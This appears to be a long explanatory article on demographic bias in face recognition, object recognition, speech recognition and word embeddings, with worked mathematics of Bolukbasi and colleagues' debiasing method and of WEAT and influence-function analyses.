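False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the high-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Most algorithms also produced two to five times as many false positives for women as for men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults. However, NIST could detect no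 difference in false positives in database-search algorithms submitted by a few developers, including the French company Idemia.

#### Where the developers were

Grother and colleagues at NIST could not see the training data, so they used each developer's location as a stand-in for the data's racial mix, an idea that goes back to a 2011 study of Western and East Asian algorithms. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, in some cases lower than on white faces.

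The reversal among Chinese algorithms is stronger evidence for the sampling explanation than anything in Gender Shades. If East Asian faces were harder to tell apart, or if the cameras had recorded them badly, Chinese algorithms should have had the same trouble with the same photographs. But a developer's location is only a crude measure of what the training data contained. Chinese developers may also have tested and adjusted their software on Chinese faces, and only some of their algorithms showed the reversal. Grother and colleagues did not try to establish causes and did not relate errors to skin tone.

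A developer's location also explains little of the difference in errors between women and men. Algorithms from many countries produced more false positives for women in nearly every dataset. Sampling could explain this only if most developers had too few women in their training data, which is possible, but NIST had no way to tell.

#### What image quality explains

Image quality accounts for much of the pattern in false negatives. In the mugshots, which police take with a standard set-up, Black people had the lowest false negative rate of any group. In the border photographs, taken quickly and in poorer conditions, the rate was generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. (The mugshot result may have another cause, since the time between two photographs has a large effect on false negatives and may have differed between groups.)

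NIST's page of current results, *FRTE Demographics*, gives two examples of how a camera can create a gap between groups. Poor lighting leaves dark skin underexposed, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people from an awkward angle. Better photography can fix both problems without changes to the training data.

False positives, by contrast, occur even in excellent photographs, and NIST attributes them mainly to the resemblance between faces. An algorithm that gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group will wrongly match them more often, and NIST lists under-representation in the training data as one possible reason for the higher scores. Poor photographic exposure is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the gap in false negatives, but it does not explain the larger gap in false positives.

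#### Current results

Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2019, but many algorithms still have large gaps between demographic groups. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) gave results for an algorithm that the Slovak company Innovatrics submitted in 2023. With the same threshold for everyone, it wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, a rate more than 200 times as high. An algorithm from the Chinese company CloudWalk did well on Chinese faces, as some Chinese algorithms had in 2019.

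Small rates matter because a search compares one face with a whole database. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is *f* and the database holds *N* people, then the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small.

Grother gave the example of a casino that keeps photographs of 500 known cheats. If each comparison of two faces has a one in a million chance of a false match, each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching a cheat, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false matches. This calculation does not apply to some search algorithms, which are designed to keep false matches steady as the database grows.

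The number of false matches also depends on who is in the database. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, and false matches occur only within a group. The false match rate per comparison is 1 in 100,000 for the smaller group and 1 in 10 million for the larger. A thousand searches for people from each group then produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. If the database held more people from the smaller group, that group's false matches would rise in proportion. A police force that photographs one group more often therefore exposes that group to more false matches, whatever data the algorithm was trained on.

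An operator can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but this increases false negatives. It can also choose an algorithm with smaller gaps between groups. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid did too little of either. Its system for spotting shoplifters produced thousands of false matches, and in 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using such technology for five years.

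### Geography in collections of images

Researchers could examine the training data for many object recognition systems because ImageNet and Open Images, two large collections used to train them, are public. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar et al., 2017) traced where the pictures came from, as far as possible. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, which has around 4% of the world's population. China and India together supplied about 3%, although they have more than a third of the world's population. About 32% of the pictures in Open Images came from the United States.

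Shankar and colleagues then tested classifiers trained on these collections with pictures from different countries. The classifiers recognised bridegrooms from the United States and Australia more reliably than bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan, whose wedding clothes look different. The skew in the data is known and probably contributed to this gap, but the researchers did not retrain the classifiers on a different mix of countries, so they could not say how much of the gap it caused.

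*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (De Vries et al., 2019) tested five commercial systems and a model trained on Tencent ML Images, a public collection of labelled pictures. The test photographs came from Dollar Street, which shows household objects from homes around the world and records each family's monthly income. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500, and 15% to 20% lower for Somalia or Burkina Faso than for the United States.

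Many of the mistakes involved ordinary things that look different in poorer homes. The systems labelled a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food but recognised a bottle of liquid soap in a British one. Other mistakes came from the surroundings. A toothbrush is harder to recognise outside a bathroom if nearly all the toothbrushes in the training pictures were in bathrooms. De Vries and colleagues also pointed to the language used to collect pictures. Developers often search the internet for English words, which can miss pictures from a country even when there are plenty online. A search for "wedding", for example, brings up different pictures from a search for the Hindi word.

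Larger models still had this problem. In 2023 Richards and colleagues tested nearly 100 vision models, including some trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, on photos of household objects from around the world. All the models had sizeable gaps in accuracy between regions, and those with better scores on standard tests often had larger gaps. Accuracy had improved everywhere, but it had improved more in regions that were already well served.

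### Speech recognition

Speech recognition software turns recordings into text. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The study compared short recordings of similar length from Black and white speakers of the same sex and similar age. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a higher rate for Black speakers. The rate was highest for Black men, at 41%.

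Many of the Black speakers used African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Speech systems of that time had two main parts that could fail on AAE, an acoustic model, which connects sounds with words, and a language model, which estimates which sequences of words are likely. Koenecke and colleagues could not inspect the inner workings of the commercial systems, so they looked for signs of which part caused the errors.

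Missing words could not explain the gap between Black and white speakers, because the systems' vocabularies included nearly all the words that either group used. The researchers ran transcripts of the interviews through publicly available language models as a substitute for the companies' own. These models handled some African American English constructions badly, such as "he a pastor" for "he is a pastor", but on average they predicted the Black speakers' words no worse than the white speakers' words.

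Koenecke and colleagues then compared errors on identical short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same sex and similar age had both happened to say. The systems still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers. Since the words were the same, the difference had to lie in the sound, and the researchers concluded that the acoustic models had probably learned from too few recordings of Black speakers. Errors also rose with the number of African American English features in a person's speech, which fits this explanation.

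Comparing matched phrases controls for wording, but region or recording conditions may also have affected the results. The Black speakers came from North Carolina, New York State and Washington, D.C., the white speakers came from California, and different research projects recorded the two groups. Even if the acoustic model is at fault, the claim that it was trained on too few Black speakers is again an inference, because only the companies could see the training data.

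*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) tested Apple's Siri and Google Assistant on people who had learned English as a second language, and found that accuracy depended on the speaker's first language. Five human experts who transcribed one set of the recordings showed no such bias, so the recordings were clear enough for a good listener to understand.

Major speech recognition systems still make far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). These errors have greater consequences now that employers score transcripts of job interviews, schools use the software for reading tests, and doctors use it to take notes on patients.

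#### Models that listen and answer

Many newer systems use a single model that takes in speech, and often images and video, and answers directly without a separate transcript. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four such models. They did fairly well on images and video, with smaller differences between groups. They were much less accurate on audio, with large gaps between age groups, sexes and languages, and often gave the same few answers regardless of who was speaking.

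Results for accents depend heavily on the task. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, accuracy ranged only from 78.75% to 80.50% across men and women with American, British and Indian accents. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect than accent, changing accuracy by as much as 5.25 points.

Open-ended requests give a model more ways to respond differently to different speakers. *VIBE* (2026) used real recordings to measure how much models' answers changed with the speaker's accent. The answers changed most when the speaker asked for advice, with an average score of 8.25, and least when the model reviewed a job candidate, at 1.97. A second collection of recordings had only 24 speakers, but ranking the models by bias on it gave much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect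 agreement).

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared how three models answered speakers with six English accents. LFM2-Audio gave its least helpful answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent and its most helpful to speakers with a southern British one, a difference of 0.59 points on the rating scale. The largest difference for Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best answers overall, was 0.14 points. Respectfulness hardly varied, with 88% of comparisons ending in ties. The evidence for a difference in helpfulness is weak, because no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English when another language model picked the best and worst answers from small groups.

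## What did Bolukbasi and colleagues find in word embeddings?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector. A program learns each word's numbers from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a popular embedding that Google had made from news articles. They found that it linked "nurse" and "receptionist" with women and "architect" and "captain" with men. Google's embedding was public, so the researchers could study the numbers themselves, whereas the auditors of face and speech software could study only a program's answers. Google had not released the news articles, so the researchers could not study those.

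### How a program learns word vectors

Google made the embedding with word2vec. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced this method in two designs. Skip-gram predicts the words around a given word, while continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) predicts a word from the words around it. Google used CBOW for the news embedding, according to a message from Mikolov quoted in Cultural Cartography's *vecs cbow300 googlenews*.

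Suppose that an article contains the sentence "The nurse checked the patient's chart". To predict "nurse", CBOW averages the vectors of the neighbouring words into a single vector *h*. Every word *w* also has a second vector, *u*, which the program uses when the word is a possible answer. The predicted probability of *w* is

*p*(*w*) = exp(*h* · *u* of *w*) / sum of exp(*h* · *u*) over all words

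The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. With millions of words in the vocabulary, the sum takes too long to compute at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore used a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real word the program draws a few random words (three, for the news embedding) and adjusts the vectors to make this quantity as large as possible:

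log σ(*h* · *u* of the real word) + sum of log σ(−*h* · *u* of each random word), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

This raises the score of the word the journalist wrote and lowers the scores of the random ones. After billions of these adjustments, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Nurse" and "doctor" end up with similar vectors because both appear with "patient" and "hospital". If journalists write "she" near "nurse" more often than near "doctor", that difference affects the vectors too.

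The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (length of *x* × length of *y*)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, so the cosine equals the inner product.

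Differences between vectors also carry information. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", a program computes king − man + woman and finds the word whose vector is closest to the result, which is "queen". The program excludes the three words in the question from the search, a rule that Nissim and colleagues later criticised. The method often fails. Mikolov and colleagues wrote a test of 19,544 analogy questions and used it to compare several model designs trained on the same text. Skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, while CBOW correctly answered 24% and 64%.

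### Occupations between "she" and "he"

The news embedding represents each of 3 million words and phrases with 300 numbers, and Google trained it on about 100 billion words. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 50,000 most frequent entries and removed any that contained capital letters, digits or punctuation or had 20 or more characters, which left 26,377. They remarked that one might have expected little gender bias from this source, since many Google News authors are professional journalists.

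They first placed occupations on a line between "she" and "he". A word's position on the line is its projection:

position of *w* = *w* · (she − he) / length of (she − he)

A positive number means the word is closer to "she". The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser. Those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protégé, philosopher, captain and architect. The researchers left out words such as "businesswoman", whose spelling shows the gender. They preferred "she" and "he" to "woman" and "man" because "man" has other uses, as in "oh man!" or "man the station".

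To see whether these positions matched people's stereotypes, they asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Ten workers in the United States rated each word. The rank correlation between the ratings and the positions was 0.51, which the researchers called strong, although one ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other (0.51² ≈ 0.26).

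The agreement between two embeddings was closer. The researchers repeated the projection with vectors that a different algorithm, GloVe, had learned from a broad collection of web pages. The two sets of positions had a rank correlation of 0.81, so the pattern was not specific to Google News or word2vec.

In the embedding, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", even though "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse". Writers tend to mention what they find unusual, so a count of such phrases would make nursing look like a male job. The embedding avoids this because a word's vector depends on all the contexts in which the word appears, not just on one phrase.

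The embedding also contained racial stereotypes. When Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the occupations onto the line between "minorities" and "whites", the words nearest "whites" included parliamentarian, legislator and lawyer, while those nearest "minorities" were butler, footballer, socialite and crooner. The researchers left measuring and removing racial stereotypes to later work.

### A program that generates analogies

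The paper takes its title from a result of ordinary vector arithmetic: the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". A single striking example could be a fluke or a lucky pick, so the researchers wrote a program that searches the whole vocabulary for word pairs that differ in the way "she" and "he" do. It gives each pair (*x*, *y*) a score:

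*S*(*x*, *y*) = cos(she − he, *x* − *y*) if the distance between *x* and *y* is at most 1, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when the step from *y* to *x* is parallel to the step from "he" to "she". The distance limit keeps the two words related in meaning. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(*x*, *y*), so a distance of at most 1 requires the cosine between *x* and *y* to be at least 0.5, an angle of at most 60 degrees. Without the limit, the best partner for almost any word would be "her", because "her" lies so far towards the female end.

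The researchers also tried the traditional approach, which picks the word pairs whose difference in vectors is nearest to "she" minus "he" in both length and direction. Many of these pairs had nothing to do with gender, such as "seventh inning" and "eighth inning", or "unemployment rate" and "jobless rate".

Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 150 best pairs from their program and asked ten workers whether each pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. A worker could answer yes to both questions.

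| Word on the "she" side | Word on the "he" side | Called it a stereotype | Called it appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| midwife | doctor | 10 | 1 |
| nurse | surgeon | 9 | 1 |
| softball | baseball | 8 | 4 |
| hairdresser | barber | 5 | 6 |
| lovely | brilliant | 4 | 0 |
| convent | monastery | 3 | 8 |
| queen | king | 0 | 10 |

According to the paper, at least five of the ten workers judged 72 of the 150 pairs appropriate and 29 (19%) stereotyped. The ratings in its appendix give 29 only if the cut-off is six votes. With a cut-off of five, 38 pairs (25%) count as stereotyped. The pair in the paper's title is not among the 150, which the program built from "she" and "he" rather than "woman" and "man".

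In an earlier workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) had workers judge many more pairs, the top 1,000 on the list. The workers judged pairs to be stereotypes 21% of the time and nonsense 32% of the time. All ten workers saw a stereotype in "surgeon" and "nurse", "Hummer" and "minivan", and "alcoholism" and "eating disorder". In 505 of the pairs, no worker saw one. Stereotypes were therefore common, but still a minority, among the pairs whose difference was most similar to that between "she" and "he".

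### One direction for gender

A measure based only on "she" and "he" also captures other features specific to those two words. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. If the words in each pair differed only in gender, subtracting one word's vector from the other's would give the same result for all ten pairs. The results vary because words can have several meanings (people can "grandfather" a regulation) and because any finite text contains chance patterns.

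Bolukbasi and colleagues checked ten gendered word pairs, such as "she" and "he", against words that Mechanical Turk workers had listed. Some of these words were male or female by definition, such as "menswear", and others by stereotype, such as "sewing". The researchers classified each word by which half of a pair it was closer to. Using "she" and "he", they classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical words correctly. Across all ten pairs, accuracy ranged from 75% to 93%.

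To find what the pairs have in common, the researchers used principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. For each pair, their code computes the midpoint and subtracts it from both words, which leaves two opposite vectors, *d* and −*d*. The gender direction *g* is the vector of length 1 that maximises

(*d*₁ · *g*)² + (*d*₂ · *g*)² + … + (*d*₁₀ · *g*)²

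The paper's text instead describes this step as an analysis of the ten difference vectors. The programmers of Responsibly, a software package that reimplements the method, marked this as a mistake. The distinction matters because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. The average of ten "female minus male" vectors mostly represents gender, so subtracting it would remove much of what the researchers were looking for.

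A single direction accounted for most of the variation among the pairs. In Responsibly's *Demo*, a re-run on the same Google vectors, this direction accounted for 60.5% of the variation and the next for 12.7%. With ten random vectors, the shares would decline gradually. The researchers concluded that one direction captures much of the gender information in the embedding, and they based both their measures and their correction on it.

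### Direct and indirect bias

Direct bias is the average overlap between the gender direction and a set *N* of words that ought to be neutral:

direct bias = average of |cos(*w*, *g*)|^*c* over all words *w* in *N*

The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. With *c* = 0, any overlap counts as 1. This could suit a program that ranks university applicants, where even a slight preference by gender would be unacceptable. With *c* = 1, the measure is the average overlap. For 327 occupations this was 0.08, and the value calculated with Responsibly was 0.073.

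Two random directions in a space of 300 dimensions have an average overlap of only about 0.046, so 0.08 is larger than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers considered it enough to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component. The average combines strongly gendered occupations with nearly neutral ones, and it ignores the sign, so it does not show whether a word leans towards women or men.

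Indirect bias concerns two words that are both supposed to be neutral. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", although receptionists have no special connection with softball. The likely reason is that all three words carry gender associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured this by splitting each vector *w* into a part along the gender direction and a remainder:

*w*_g = (*w* · *g*)*g* and *w*_r = *w* − *w*_g

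They then compared the similarity of the full vectors with the similarity of the remainders:

β(*w*, *v*) = [*w* · *v* − cos(*w*_r, *v*_r)] / (*w* · *v*)

An example with three numbers per word shows how β works. Let the gender direction be (1, 0, 0), the vector for "receptionist" be (0.5, 0.866, 0) and the vector for "softball" be (0.5, 0, 0.866). Both word vectors have length 1.

1. The similarity of the full vectors is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0 + 0 × 0.866 = 0.25.
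2. Without the gender part, the remainders are (0, 0.866, 0) and (0, 0, 0.866).
3. The remainders are at right angles, so their cosine is 0.
4. β = (0.25 − 0) / 0.25 = 1.

In this example, all of the similarity comes from gender. For the real vectors of "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%, so about a third of the similarity remained after the researchers removed the gender direction. β was 35% for "waitress" and "softball", and 42% for "maestro" and "football". For "pitcher" and "softball", it was −1%, which means that removing gender made the two words very slightly more similar, as one would expect of words with a real connection.

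These percentages depend on *g* containing all the gender information in a vector. If some of it lies in other directions, β counts it as ordinary meaning. β also couldn't be checked against an independent figure, because nobody knows how much of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" should remain.

### Why correct an embedding?

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a hypothetical web search to explain how software that uses an embedding could do harm. They imagined someone searching for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory had 127 student pages that differed only in the name. A search engine can use an embedding to find pages whose words are related to the query, for example by matching "PhD student" with "graduate research assistant". But the embedding places computer science terms closer to male names than to female ones. The engine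 would therefore rank John's page above Mary's, even if the two pages were otherwise identical. Fewer people would then find Mary, and the gender gap in the field could widen.

The example is hypothetical. Researchers had shown that word vectors could improve search results, but Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote in the workshop paper that they did not know which mainstream search engines, if any, used them. They also did not compare how strong the stereotypes were in a finished product and in the news articles. They therefore argued that bias amplification, in which a model's output shows a stronger association than its training data did, was a risk, but they did not measure it.

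They also answered two objections. One is that the embedding merely reflects society, so people should "debias society rather than word embeddings". They replied that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, so a corrected embedding could help in a small way to reduce bias in society, and that machine learning should at least not make the bias worse. Their reply depends on the claim that software feeds society's stereotypes back into it, which they illustrate mainly with the search engine example.

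The other objection is that the associations can be useful statistics. If most programmers are men, a program may be better at guessing whom a pronoun refers to when it uses the original vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that this might be true of particular applications, but they recommended erring on the side of neutrality because of the risk of discrimination.

### Hard and soft correction

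Retraining on different text was not an option, because the news articles were not public. The correction had to work on the finished vectors.

Schmidt (2015) had already tried something similar in a blog post, *Rejecting the gender binary*. Schmidt trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews of teachers and subtracted the differences between "he" and "she" and between "man" and "woman" from every word. "Guy" went from the 1,826th closest word to "she" to roughly the sixth. Schmidt then searched for words that matched once gender was removed, and the pairs included "genius" with "goddess" and "surgeon" with "nurse". Schmidt wanted to study how students write about men and women. But working programs usually need the information that a queen is a woman, so Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove gender from "nurse" and keep it in "queen".

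Their main method, hard correction, has two steps once the gender direction is known. The first is to neutralise. For every word that should be neutral, the program subtracts the gender part and scales the rest back to length 1:

new *w* = (*w* − *w*_g) / length of (*w* − *w*_g)

In the example with three numbers, "receptionist" becomes (0, 1, 0) and "softball" becomes (0, 0, 1). Their similarity falls from 0.25 to 0.

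Neutralising alone can leave a difference between the two words of a gendered pair. Suppose that "grandmother" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and "babysit", after neutralising, is (0, 0, 1). "Babysit" no longer has a gender component, yet its similarity is 0.48 with "grandmother" and 0 with "grandfather", because the grandparents also differ in the third number. The second step, equalise, removes such differences:

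1. Average the two words and drop the gender part of the average. This gives *ν* = (0, 0.72, 0.24), which both words will now share.
2. Give the words opposite gender parts, of the size that restores their length to 1. That size is √(1 − 0.72² − 0.24²), or about 0.65.
3. "Grandmother" is now (0.65, 0.72, 0.24) and "grandfather" is (−0.65, 0.72, 0.24). "Babysit" has a similarity of 0.24 with each.

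Real pairs are rarely symmetrical before equalising. In Responsibly's re-run, "queen" started at 0.35 on the gender direction and "king" at −0.15, and equalising moved them to 0.43 and −0.43. The word "male" started slightly on the female side, which Bolukbasi and colleagues guessed was because of phrases such as "male nurse". When both words in a pair start on the same side, the program has to subtract the midpoint of their gender parts before it rescales them. Otherwise "male" and "female" would both end up on the female side, with identical vectors.

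Equalising also erases differences that have nothing to do with stereotypes. A company may "grandfather" an old contract into new rules, but nobody "grandmothers" one, and a program that predicts text should know this. For such uses the researchers offered soft correction, which looks for a compromise. It applies one transformation *T* to all the vectors and chooses *T* to minimise

(change in the similarities between all words) + λ × (overlap between neutral words and the gender direction)

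Both terms are sums of squares. A large λ gives the same result as neutralising, while a small λ leaves the vectors almost unchanged. The researchers set λ to 0.2. Computing the first term directly would require a 400,000 by 400,000 table of similarities, but a standard factorisation of the matrix reduces the problem to a 300 by 300 table.

### Fewer stereotyped analogies, similar test scores

After hard correction, the analogy program produced a new list of 150 pairs, and workers judged 6% of them stereotyped, down from 19% before. The appendix gives a fall from 25% to 9% with the cut-off at five votes. The program completed "he is to doctor as she is to …" with "nurse" when it used the original vectors and "physician" when it used the corrected ones. It still produced appropriate pairs such as "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer". Soft correction removed fewer stereotypes.

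The vectors performed about as well as before on three standard tests. Two compare the similarity of word vectors with people's ratings of how related the words are, and the third uses analogy questions.

| Score | Word similarity (RG) | Word similarity (WS) | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Hard correction | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Soft correction | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

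Much of the fall in stereotyped pairs follows from the arithmetic. After equalising, "she" and "he" differ only along the gender direction, and neutralised words have no component along it. A pair such as "nurse" and "surgeon" therefore scores exactly zero, and the program can find only pairs with at least one word that kept its gender. All nine pairs that six or more workers still called stereotypes contain such a word. They include "hostess" with "bartender", "ballerina" with "dancer" and "maid" with "housekeeper". In Responsibly's re-run, the program ran out of real pairs before the 120th. After that, the scores were practically zero and the pairs made no sense, such as "bought" with "rented".

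The analogy test could confirm that the correction did what its formulas require, but it could not detect gender information outside the chosen direction, which Gonen and Goldberg looked for in 2019. For indirect bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues had only examples. After the correction, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" among the five occupations closest to "softball", while "bookkeeper" remained.

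### Whose judgement?

Google trained the embeddings on news text that no annotator had labelled. The right answer for each prediction was the word a journalist had written, so label bias from careless or prejudiced annotation could not arise. Human judgement entered later, when the researchers had to decide which associations were stereotypes and which words should be neutral.

Mechanical Turk workers decided which word pairs reflected stereotypes. The researchers chose workers in the United States because stereotypes differ between cultures, and asked them about their culture's stereotypes rather than their own views. They expected this to produce more consistent answers, and thought people might be uncomfortable discussing their own biases. The instructions may have influenced the results, because they gave "doctor" for men and "nurse" for women as an example of a stereotype, and the pairs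 with the most votes included midwife–doctor, nurse–surgeon and registered nurse–physician. The 19% is therefore the share of pairs that a small group of Americans called stereotypes after seeing that example. A group in another country might have produced a different figure for the same vectors.

The researchers themselves made the second decision, about which words may keep their gender. They searched the dictionary database WordNet for words whose definitions mention terms such as "woman", "man", "sister" or "husband", and reviewed the results by hand. This left 218 words, including obvious entries such as "queen" and "uncle", but also "feminism", "ballerina", "handyman" and "beard". They treated doubtful words as neutral, along with all words for clothing, since people of every gender wear every kind of garment. Bolukbasi and colleagues called the choice subjective and advised developers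 to adapt the list to their own application.

A classifier then extended the list to all 3 million entries and marked 6,449 of them as gendered. In tests on the smaller vocabulary, it was right 95% of the time when gendered and neutral words counted equally. Its F-score, which combines the share of gendered words it found with the share of its choices that were correct, was 0.63 out of 1. Gendered words are so rare that even a low error rate on neutral words produces many false additions. Responsibly found that one of these, "teenager", still leaned toward one gender after the correction because the classifier had marked it as gendered.

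## Which texts give word embeddings their gender associations?

Bolukbasi and colleagues could not trace the gender associations in their word embeddings to particular articles, because Google had not released its news collection. Later researchers traced similar associations to articles in a New York Times archive. Deleting fewer than 1% of the articles almost eliminated the association between men and science on a standard test, though part of that effect came from a weakness in the test. Whether such texts misrepresent men and women depends on whom they are meant to represent.

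### From counts to vectors

The second embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined was made with GloVe. Its gender associations are easier to trace to the training text than those of a word2vec embedding, because GloVe starts from a table of counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) count how often each word *j* appears within a few words of each word *i*, and call this number *X*ᵢⱼ.

In a collection of 6 billion words, for example, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice". "Water", which is related to both, and "fashion", which is related to neither, had ratios close to 1. Such ratios therefore reflect much of the difference in meaning between two words.

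GloVe gives each word a vector *w*, a second vector *u* for its role as a neighbour, and two single numbers, *b* and *c*, that allow for how common the word is. The training program adjusts all of these to make the following sum as small as possible:

*J* = sum over all pairs of *f*(*X*ᵢⱼ) × (*w*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ − log *X*ᵢⱼ)²

The inner product of two word vectors should match the logarithm of how often the two words appear together, adjusted for how common each word is. A pair that appears together *x* times gets a weight *f*(*x*) of (*x*/100)^0.75 if *x* is below 100, and 1 otherwise. The weight is therefore about 0.03 for a pair that appears together once and 0 for a pair that never does.

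If the fit were perfect and *b* fully allowed for how common "she" and "he" are, it would follow that

(*w* of she − *w* of he) · *u* of nurse = log (*P*(nurse near she) / *P*(nurse near he))

Here *P* is the share of a word's neighbours that are "nurse". The result is log 4, or about 1.4, if that share is four times as large for "she" as for "he", and 0 if the shares are equal. The gender difference in the vectors therefore comes directly from the counts.

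### A test borrowed from psychology

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, compared the associations in word embeddings with those of people. Psychologists measure people's associations with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they pair concepts. People respond faster when they see the two concepts as related. Caliskan and colleagues' Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces response time with the cosine between word vectors.

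To test whether science is more "male" than the arts, WEAT first gives each science or arts word *w* a score:

*s*(*w*) = average cosine of *w* with male words − average cosine of *w* with female words

It then compares the two sets:

effect size = (average *s* of science words − average *s* of arts words) / standard deviation of *s* over all these words

If two science words score 0.04 and 0.06, and two arts words score −0.05 and −0.03, the averages differ by 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.053. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which is 1.7 out of a maximum of 2. It would still be 1.7 if every score were ten times smaller, because it measures how cleanly the two sets separate rather than how strongly any word is associated with one gender.

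Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors that Pennington's team had trained on 840 billion words of web text. They tried eight IATs for which word lists existed, and the embedding showed the same association as people in all eight. Five of them were:

| Comparison | People (IAT) | Embedding (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, with pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American and African American names, with pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
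| Male and female names, with career and family words | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts words, with male and female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts words, with male and female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |

Readers can compare the direction of each association across the two columns but not its size, because the IAT figures reflect variation among people and the WEAT figures reflect variation among words.

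The measured gender association also depends on which words are tested. The career and family test used only eight male and eight female names. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) found the same clear gap with those names in another GloVe embedding, but only minor differences with a much longer list of baby names.

### Tracing a score to newspaper articles

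WEAT gives a single score for a whole embedding. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) defined a document's contribution to that score as the embedding's score minus the score it would have had if trained without that document.

Brunet and colleagues estimated how individual articles in a New York Times archive affect the gender associations of a word embedding. They used influence functions, a statistical technique that predicts how a fitted model would shift if its data changed slightly. Measuring the effects directly would require deleting one article, training a new embedding and repeating this for every article. The archive runs from 1987 to 2007 and has 1,412,846 articles and 976 million words, so that would take over a million rounds of training.

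GloVe's counts make the first step simple, since deleting an article just subtracts its counts from the table. The method then estimates where each word's vector would move:

new *w*ᵢ ≈ old *w*ᵢ − *H*ᵢ⁻¹ × (slope of the loss without the article − slope of the loss with it)

The slopes show the direction in which the old vector is now off. The curvature of the loss, *H*ᵢ, is how sharply the loss rises as the vector leaves its best position. The vector moves only slightly where the curvature is high.

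A full calculation for this archive would need a curvature table of about 86 million by 86 million. Brunet and colleagues therefore treated the neighbour vectors *u* and the numbers *b* and *c* as fixed. Each word then has its own 200 by 200 table, and only the 32 words in the test need new vectors.

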